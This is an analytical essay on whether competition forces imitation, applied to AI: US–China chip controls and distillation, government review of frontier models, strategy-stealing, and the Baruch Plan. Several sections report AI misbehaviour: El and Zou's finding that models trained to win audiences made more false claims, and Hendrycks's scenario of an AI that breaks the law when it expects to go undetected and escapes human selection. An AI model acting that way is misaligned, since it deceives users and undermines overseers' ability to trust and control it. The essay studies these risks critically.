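One of their suggestions uses imitation to make AI safer. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to keep AI under control gains when its rivals copy the method. Similarly, the United States told the Soviet Union during the cold war about devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Schmookler's parable includes no tribe that wants its enemy to copy it. The suggestion works only for safety methods that do not also make AI more capable, and developers often find it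 hard to separate safety from capability.

### What China has copied

Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, training a smaller model on answers from a stronger one. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters reporters found many more cases when they reviewed over 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

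An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have nearly caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation may therefore be more useful for staying close to the leading models than for overtaking them.

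Distillation is also poor evidence for selection for power, because it is cheap and useful even without a dangerous rival. Developers worldwide do it, and it isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI to factories, but contain no instruction to distil American models. Military research fits the parable better. Reuters reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) that Chinese military researchers trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

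American policy has probably increased the copying. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one difficult answer and use it many times.

The same controls gave China another reason to make its own chips, which it was already trying to do. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015. Anthropic uses this history to argue that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency. However, the controls do seem to have strengthened it. In 2024 China added 344 billion yuan to the fund, about as much as in its first two rounds combined, and in 2025 regulators told large companies to stop buying some of the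 chips that Nvidia could still sell them.

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output rose, because Nvidia's output is also growing. The estimate suggests that a country can spend heavily for a decade to copy a rival's technology and still fail to catch up.

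China has had to give up little to do this. The party already believed in state investment and national self-reliance, so buying machine tools and building chip factories did not threaten its way of governing. Japan's samurai lost their stipends and swords, but no comparable group in China has lost its position because of AI.

### Export controls and public stakes

The United States has tried to keep China from getting its chip technology instead of copying China's strengths, a response that Schmookler's four outcomes leave out. American officials did not need to learn this approach from China. During the cold war, the United States and its allies kept a common list of technologies that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

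Rivalry is plainly the main reason for the controls, but other considerations have sometimes outweighed it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take such exceptions as a sign that the government was not consistently racing. In November 2026 the government said it would tighten the restrictions again.

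China has copied the American use of export controls. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. The United States had long applied a similar rule to foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the new controls a month later as part of a truce. China's controls are a clearer case of imitation than distillation is, because they reduce the exporter's own sales and make little sense without a rival to put pressure on.

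The US government has also begun to buy shares in private companies, which looks more like Chinese practice. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. China had restricted exports of some rare earths that April, so the deal is strongly linked to the rivalry between the two countries. In August the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which it had already promised the company as grants.

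Intel's case has several explanations. The United States depends on Taiwan for its best chips, so it has a strategic reason to keep Intel going. But Intel was also losing money, and Trump said taxpayers should get something in return for the grants. The United States had bought shares in failing companies before, including General Motors in 2009, without copying another country.

The resemblance to China is still limited, because a small stake with a board seat can give officials more influence over a company than a larger stake without one. Chinese state bodies have bought stakes of only 1 per cent in important subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance, but the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. The US government took 10 per cent of Intel without a seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

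### The government's control over new models

Controlling the release of AI models is a bigger change for the United States. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump repealed an order that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump saw the requirement as a threat to America's lead over China.

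On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that asked developers to submit powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order called the review voluntary and said that it did not authorise licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the move as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners, but the American public also lost access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July it had permission for a general release.

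In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A supporter of light regulation also reached this conclusion in June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). A White House official disputed it, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but CNBC's other sources said officials were by then choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

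Since August 2023, China has formally required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public an AI service that could influence opinion, and the service must uphold "core socialist values". Both governments now examine important models before the public can use them. But nobody has shown that American officials took the idea from China, and several other explanations fit the facts at least as well.

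The simplest explanation for the order is that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Even a government with no foreign rivals would have had to worry about criminals. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* attributes the order to the administration's general preference for wide discretion rather than ordinary rules. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the "supply chain risk" label, so it may have been more willing to act against Anthropic than against other companies.

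Rivalry with China worked mainly against the restrictions. When Trump postponed the order in May, he said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. After the restrictions came in, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If the government had cared only about beating China, it would probably have let Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models. Fear of what foreigners might do with the models did affect how the government restricted them, since export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands. Even so, the change is weak evidence that competition forces a democracy to govern like its rival.

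### What the controls cost

The direct harm has been small so far. The public went without Anthropic's models for 19 days and waited 12 days for GPT-5.6. These delays are easy to defend if the government was giving companies time to fix software flaws that the models could exploit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary, but reports that Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

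The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it, so developers do not know exactly what a model must do to pass, and voters cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. In theory, the government could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. It could also hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's, or demand changes to what a model says about politics.

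There is no public evidence that the government has done any of these things. It has shown some interest in the content of models' answers, since Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 not to buy what he called "woke" AI. That order covers only models the government buys, whereas China's rules apply to services for the public. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. Under these conditions, the government could respond to a hacking risk without the public having to trust officials' motives.

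American courts may limit the government's power to regulate AI models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate models that anyone can download. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether the numbers that make up a model count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free speech protections.

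The same problem arose in 1979, when the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. Fear of a rival had produced broad secrecy laws that outlasted the original emergency, but the magazine could still fight the order in public and eventually print its article. A company can also challenge an AI restriction in court, but this may be hard if the government never issues a formal refusal and only asks the company to wait, as it asked OpenAI.

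## Selection among AI systems, and whether good aims survive it

Schmookler feared that a defender would take on its rival's aims along with its methods. In principle, it could copy only the methods. A peaceful tribe could drill, build and expand exactly as the aggressor does, then use its gains to live as it had always wanted once it was safe. AI researchers have debated whether this would work, because they expect powerful AI systems with very different aims to compete for the same resources.

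### Stealing a strategy

The best-known statement of the idea is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He took the name from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which having an extra mark on the board never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

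Christiano imagines that people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with alien aims controls 1 per cent. If people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group copies the AI's methods of gaining influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI. People then keep their 99 per cent. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of people with the same resources has one that works about as well. It also assumes that the influence is flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

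The groups would need their own equally capable AI systems that did what people wanted, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would. They would also have to ask for the right things, since someone who tells an AI to start a car company will probably gain less influence than someone who tells it to acquire whatever will be most useful later. People who reject every plan they can't understand may lose to an AI that doesn't need human approval.

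Under the strategy-stealing assumption, defenders must copy aggressors, but they need not lose anything in the long run by doing so, as long as they remember what they were defending.

### Waste that everyone regrets and rivals who want it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this assumption in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025 and in the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*. He thinks people confuse two ways competition can destroy what they value.

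One kind of competition is negative-sum, such as an arms race between countries that would both rather spend the money on something else. Agreement is hard to reach, but every participant wants it, so Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better ways of bargaining and making commitments will help. In the other kind, good aims are themselves a handicap, and an agreement may be impossible because one side has no reason to want it.

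Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two imaginary AIs. The first wants only to make paperclips, a standard example in AI safety of a pointless aim. It needs resources to make paperclips, so it has as much reason as any other agent to avoid waste. If it and a kinder rival were both wasting resources in a race to settle the galaxy, they could both gain by agreeing to slow down.

The second AI, like a swarm of locusts, aims to grow and consume as fast as possible and has no further use for what it takes. If burning up a whole galaxy would let it reach the next one 1 per cent faster, it would burn the galaxy. A rival that hoped to fill the galaxy with happy people could copy this method only by destroying what it wanted the galaxy for. The rival can't propose a truce either, because the second AI doesn't mind the waste.

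Carlsmith later regretted the word "locust", which makes such beings sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He also lists more ordinary handicaps for those with good aims. They may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective political system may depend on exploiting people, so anyone who adopts it to protect human welfare damages that welfare. People with good aims may also have frail human bodies to look after, or may stop to consider whether they are making a mistake while a less reflective rival moves ahead.

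He thinks Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) does not separate the two problems clearly enough. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which invokes Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In the essay, Moloch stands for the reason a system that everyone hates can continue. In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, people compete for one thing, and some find they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who refuse fall behind, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. *Notes From Moloch* collects examples, including overfishing and auctions in which the losers must also pay their bids.

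Fishing crews would accept a catch limit if they could trust one another to keep it, and Schmookler's Iowa farmers would accept a rule to protect the soil on the same condition. The parable's aggressor would not accept a general peace, because it expects to do better by conquest. Its neighbours' peaceful way of life puts them at a disadvantage, so the parable begins with the harder of Carlsmith's two problems.

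How hard the defenders' problem is depends on what the aggressor wants. A tribe that needs farmland may settle for tribute or a share of the valley, much as the paperclip maker would settle for a slower race. A tribe that wants conquest for its own sake would not settle for less, and Schmookler expects selection to favour that kind of tribe over time. The defenders may also arm against one another. This arming is negative-sum, and they could end it by agreement.

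### What it costs to spend a tenth

Suppose two actors each start with 1 unit of wealth and earn 10 per cent a year on it. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its return on things it values and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year.

| Years | Size of the reinvestor relative to the spender | Spender's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% |
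| 200 | 6.2 | 14% |
| 500 | 96 | 1% |

The spender still gets richer. After a century it has 5,529 units and has spent another 614 on what it cares about. If each actor is safe in its own territory, the spender has a good life and little reason to envy the reinvestor's 13,781 units. Its falling share matters if the reinvestor can use its greater wealth to take what the spender has.

If two actors both want to spend but each reinvests everything out of fear of the other, their competition is negative-sum. They could agree to each spend a tenth of their resources, and each would still hold half of the total. If one of them is a power-maximiser, it will refuse, because it only wants growth.

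The spender can still try strategy-stealing. It reinvests everything for a century, also reaches 13,781 units, and only then starts spending on what it values. This is better than spending along the way if it can wait and its aims survive the wait. But suppose that an actor that puts off everything it values has a 1 per cent chance each year of ceasing to care about it. The chance that it still cares after a century is 37 per cent, so on average only about 5,044 units will go to its original aims. An actor that spends along the way has 6,143 units, counting what it has already spent.

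A small yearly risk of forgetting what the power was for is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. Schmookler would expect the risk to be larger, because people who spend their lives acquiring power have time to grow fond of it. Carlsmith also sees some pressure in this direction, because an actor that comes to value power for itself no longer has to keep its original purpose in mind, which may give it an advantage.

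### How bad a world of power-maximisers would be

Carlsmith thinks many writers on the far future underestimate what would win an unlimited competition when they imagine something like a grey mould spreading across the stars. Locusts eat a field and starve, but a successful power-maximiser would have to build excellent spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals, so it would know a great deal. It would also be conscious if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. Its world might be as varied as an ecosystem.

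Carlsmith finds this only mildly comforting. An intelligent, conscious being may still suffer or cause suffering. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but kindness to those who can offer nothing in return would be much less likely to. Overall, he thinks such a world could be very bad, and that this is plausible enough to justify some limits on competition. But the limits also worry him, because they could require a great deal of central control.

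He also admits that the argument gives him an unfair advantage, because he can choose the rival. If the strongest rival also refuses to lie, honesty is no handicap. Nobody has shown that real competition will produce anything like a pure power-maximiser. The facts of warfare also matter. If whoever reaches a resource first can easily defend it, a power-maximiser might take only what its rivals were slow to reach.

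### Models trained to win customers

Some evidence comes from existing AI systems. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win an audience makes them less honest. They had two small, publicly downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and post about the news.

For each product, candidate or news story, a model instructed to stay truthful wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who said what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the more popular message. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task and had a larger model, GPT-4o,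 look for problems such as claims that the product description did not support.

Some of the paper's alarming headline figures combine results from different models or training methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods. The results below all come from one method, text feedback. The win rates compare each trained model with the same model before training, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

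| Model and job | Win rate | False or unsupported claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six rows, mostly from a low level. The largest relative increase, 189 per cent, was for Qwen on social media, where false posts rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. Some of the errors were small. One model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, and another said without basis that a watch case was silicone.

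An honest rival could apparently have copied most of what worked without lying. Llama's sales pitches won about 6 percentage points more often than they would in an even contest, but the share containing false claims rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch won purely because it was false, lying would explain only about a twentieth of the improvement. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation gives less than half. However, these counts miss vague boasts such as "high-quality materials", which may win customers without being clearly false.

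El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models won at least as often on average, but the effect on honesty was less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18 per cent and populist rhetoric in elections by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. On social media, one version of Llama won 55 per cent of its contests while its disinformation fell by a quarter.

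Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. That supports using simulated customers to measure persuasion, but unlike real customers, they could not return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that human feedback might penalize such invented product claims.

The experiment also tests the effect of training on popularity more than the effect of fearing rivals. A monopolist who trained a model to maximize sales might get the same dishonesty. Competition would add pressure to use such a model even after its developer noticed the dishonesty, but the study does not measure that pressure.

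### The case that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) makes a broader argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He points out that natural selection can work on AI systems as well as on living things. Companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones or imitate their rivals' designs, and make more use of those that perform well.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI's motives. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law for profit when it expects to go undetected. Hendrycks expects companies that loosen such limits to outcompete those that keep them. He also expects companies to hand over more and more decisions to AIs, since checking an AI's work takes time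 and the AI will usually have been right. AI generations may eventually last minutes, so selection could work much faster on AIs than it does on animals.

Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, others will build less scrupulous systems that beat them. This is close to the parable, with developers in place of tribes. The systems that care about people have a handicap that Carlsmith lists: an honest actor can't copy a dishonest strategy without giving up its honesty.

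Evolution has often produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people from AI systems. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would resemble one another far more than they resemble us. Animals also help partners who can return the favour, but an AI that does everything better than people would have little to gain from them. Cooperative groups of AI systems might do better without people to look after.

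Hendrycks's argument is weakest while people do the selecting. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years, and the docile ones prospered. Buyers of AI also want obedience, and they will avoid a model if they notice it lying to them. He replies that people may lose this control once AI systems design their own successors or buyers can no longer tell a good model from a deceptive one.

The advantage of breaking rules also depends on how well they are enforced. Suppose an illegal act earns a company $10,000 and carries a fine of $100,000. It pays on average only if the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. If the chance is higher, an AI that never breaks the law earns more, and the selection that Hendrycks fears would favour it. He agrees that institutions could change the outcome, and proposes regulation and more careful design of AI systems' aims.

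### Firms and states that stop needing people

Selection could harm people even if every AI obeyed its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore have to make things that people want and pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

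If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers and managers will fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues add that the shift to AI may reinforce itself. A firm that expects to automate a job soon has little reason to train anyone for it, and young people have little reason to learn it. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more attractive.

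Governments face the same pressure from rival states. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence, economic planning and administration may fall behind one that lets AI systems act faster. As more of a government's revenue comes from AI companies, it also depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, whose rulers can often ignore citizens because they don't need their taxes. Automating the police would remove another limit on rulers, the chance that officers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

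This would reverse part of what happened in Meiji Japan, where military competition made the government depend more on ordinary people. A state that relies on its people's skills and willingness to fight has some reason to listen to them. On this view, competition led states to treat people better only because, for a while, people were useful.

People might try to use one part of society to protect another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on changing the law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The researchers write that decision-makers who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

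They distinguish two possible outcomes. People might stay comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can use these resources more profitably. The spender in the investment example shows how the first outcome could lead to the second. The spender's wealth keeps rising, but so does the power of a rival that wants the same things.

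Carlsmith accepts that human workers will be uncompetitive but thinks human aims might survive anyway. A parent can hire a guard to protect their children without being stronger than a burglar. Similarly, AI systems could work and fight on people's behalf and bring them the proceeds. Whether this answers Kulveit and colleagues depends on why AI systems would keep serving people who had lost their other leverage over them. If the AI systems' own aims are good, people may not need that leverage, but if their loyalty rests on law or ownership, people still need a government that will uphold those laws or property rights.

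### Resistance and cooperation

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in accounts of gradual disempowerment hardly fight back. Jedlička notes that the feedback in the scenario only ever makes things worse. New technology has also provoked opposition, and people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it if enough customers believe it. Fear of AI could similarly lead to strikes, bans or political conflict long before AI could replace most people.

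Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, so the omission is less complete than Jedlička suggests. But they mostly explain how companies and governments would overcome resistance, and say little about how resistance might win. The parable also raises a difficulty that Jedlička's criticism does not resolve, which is that a country whose citizens keep people in charge may still lose to a rival whose citizens do not. To avoid this, resistance would have to succeed in several leading countries, or keeping people involved would have to reduce a country's power less than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

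Others think competition is less hostile to good aims than these arguments suggest. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that the outlook improves greatly if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Even so, in the investment example, an actor that gave away 5 per cent of its return would see its share of the total fall from half to 39 per cent in a century if nobody gave anything back. But if its generosity attracted better partners and raised its return from 10 per cent to a little over 10.5, it would stay ahead of the selfish actor. The outcome depends on whether others can recognise a generous actor and prefer to deal with it.

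In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. Millidge points out that human evolution was competitive and still produced things we call good, but does not think competition always does this. Cooperation may be useful enough to appear again among AI systems, but it might not include people. Humans learned to cooperate mainly with others of roughly equal power, and they have treated weaker animals much worse.

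Carlsmith uses a story about three fish to answer the claim that we should trust competition because it made us. A small fish gives rise to a middle-sized one, which eats it. The middle-sized fish may feel that producing bigger fish has worked out well so far, but it would be foolish to produce a big one. He adds that markets serve people well partly because governments forbid firms from robbing or killing their competitors, and because people have money to spend. Both conditions could weaken if AI systems or their owners held most of the wealth.

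Whether states would have to sacrifice their citizens to keep up is also disputed. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to show that competition between states can settle into a pattern that preserves citizens' welfare. This can happen, for example, when only two states compete, a case in which Schmookler also saw more hope. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in AI, so a two-state contest is a reasonable approximation for now, but it will become less accurate if cheaper models let many more states and companies compete.

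## Putting rivals under a common authority

Schmookler thinks anarchy lets the most aggressive society set the terms for the rest, so his remedy is an order strong enough to stop a conqueror. In his 2017 restatement, he wants to reduce anarchy and eventually eliminate it, so that societies can choose to be "weak but secure and viable". A tribe in such a world could keep its way of life even if its neighbours' way produced better soldiers. The danger is that the people who run this order become the next conquerors.

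### Schmookler and the anarchists

*Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'* (Davis, Schmookler and Manes, 1985) records a two-year argument about this danger in the magazine of Earth First!, a radical environmental movement in the United States. John Davis, an editor at the magazine, reviewed Schmookler's book and complained that it explained humanity's troubles without offering a solution. Schmookler answered that people would have to build an order to limit their own power, and admitted that he had no plan for doing so. Several self-described anarchists among the readers then objected that he had treated the solution as the problem.

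Part of the quarrel was about the word "anarchy". Schmookler called a system anarchic to the extent that it can't prevent foreseeable violence or domination by one of its parts against another. By this definition, Nazi Germany and Lebanon during its civil war were both anarchic. A world tyranny would be too, so it could not count as his remedy. But the definition doesn't make an attempt at the remedy any less likely to end in tyranny.

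Christoph Manes, a scholar of Norse literature, agreed that when one community centralises its power, its neighbours must copy it, flee or perish. But he objected that a world authority would need weapons, roads, factories and a hierarchy of officials, and would have to exploit nature to support them. Raids between small communities had never threatened the planet, he argued, but industrial states had built nuclear arsenals. The novelist Edward Abbey feared that a world government would become a planetary tyranny.

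Manes also imagined an alternative, in which communities had laws but no rulers and their members knew from history what centralised states had done. If one community began to centralise, the others would join forces to stop it rather than copy it, because they would know that copying it meant destroying their own way of life. He cited Iceland, which by his count had held off feudal Europe for five centuries without a king or a standing army.

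Iceland is a weaker example than Manes thought. Its independence lasted less than four centuries, from settlement around 870 until the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway in 1262–64, and the Atlantic protected it throughout. By the end a few families had gathered most of the chieftaincies and were fighting one another, and many farmers hoped the king would bring peace. Power had concentrated without a foreign conqueror, much as Schmookler would have expected.

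Schmookler replied that anarchists can't explain where the first states came from. People once lived in the small, self-governing communities that Manes wanted, and states grew out of them independently about half a dozen times, in places as far apart as China and Peru. He recognised Manes's alliance of free communities as a form of collective security, which he thought unreliable because distant members may decide that the danger doesn't concern them. The members of the League of Nations had promised to protect one another, but when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, they imposed only limited sanctions that left out oil.

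Yet Schmookler chose nearly the same remedy for the world as a whole. Nobody could escape a world tyranny, so he preferred collective security backed by a small international peacekeeping force. He reserved limited central government for lower levels, where a tyranny would do less harm. He compared himself to the philosopher John Locke in holding that people should give up only the liberties they must and build every possible safeguard against their protectors.

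In their last exchange, Manes set war aside and argued that any central power depends on destroying wilderness. Schmookler pointed out that herders without strong states had turned much of the Middle East into desert, and that Germanic tribes had cleared great forests. These examples show that people can ruin land without a state, but they don't address Manes's point that a force able to police the world would need substantial industry.

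The more serious difficulty is that, as Schmookler himself wrote, his system could work only if the strongest states had very little military power compared with the collective response. Among ten equal states, as among the ten tribes, any two can stop an attacker at the start. But if two states have a strength of 100 each and the other eight have 10 each, the eight have only 80 between them and can't stop either superpower without the other's help. The superpowers would have to disarm before the system could protect anyone, and they have the least reason to, because they can already protect themselves.

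If the superpowers did disarm, the remedy would remove most of the defender's reason to imitate. Schmookler doesn't explain how to persuade them.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its greatest military advantage, the atomic bomb, to an international body. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise cheating.

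The plan's cleverest feature was a rule that only the Authority could run enrichment plants. It came from a State Department report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen that spring. An inspector who visits a national enrichment plant normally has to work out whether its owners want fuel or bombs. Under this rule the inspector wouldn't need to know their intentions, because any national plant would already be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain too much by seizing those on its own soil.

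Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant might still have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted violators to be punished swiftly and the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. Automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

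The order of the steps also mattered. The nations would first agree on a charter. The Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would hand over information and plants in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system, including the punishments, was working.

A 1972 congressional study, available from govinfo, explains why the Americans insisted on this. Vannevar Bush argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so if the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be stronger. Acheson thought the early stages would show whether other countries were acting in good faith. Lilienthal's advisers feared that writing distrust into the plan would put other countries off, but they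 gave way.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The two sequences would have left the rivals in very different positions if the agreement had collapsed partway through.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Still has its bombs, and knows more about Soviet mines and factories | Has destroyed its bombs, with no inspectors in the Soviet Union |
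| **Soviet Union** | Has no bomb, has let inspectors in and has given up control of its uranium | Has kept its army and its secrets, and perhaps a hidden bomb project |

Each side proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. The United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so they could not disarm in matching steps. If each had owned a hundred similar bombs, they could have destroyed ten at a time without either ever being more than ten behind. The Soviet Union's main concession would have been to give up its secrecy, which it could not have taken back if the Americans changed their minds.

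Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but would not let inspectors stay permanently and proposed little for finding hidden plants. Openness would also have revealed how weak the war had left the country. Another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, complained that the United States would dominate the Authority because it could always count on a majority, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

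The voting supports Vyshinsky's complaint. The commission approved its first report, based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1948 the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. Without a veto, a body in which the Soviet Union had hardly any allies could have punished it. Even some delegates who had applauded Baruch's speech thought privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

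Better terms might have made no difference, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

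The Americans may also have felt little urgency. Bush and the chemist James Conant thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, but General Groves thought twenty years was more likely. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work that November.

The Baruch Plan, once fully carried out, would have removed the Soviet Union's reason to copy the American bomb, because no country would have had one. Until then, it required the Soviet Union to stay unarmed beside an armed rival, the situation in which a defender has most reason to imitate. Argentina and Brazil later avoided this problem because neither had a bomb yet, so they could open similar nuclear programmes to each other at the same time.

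### Threatening sabotage instead of matching a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to do without a common authority. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Like Katzke and Futerman, the three think that a state racing to superintelligence might provoke its rivals to attack the project, because the rivals would be in danger whether or not that state kept control of its AI.

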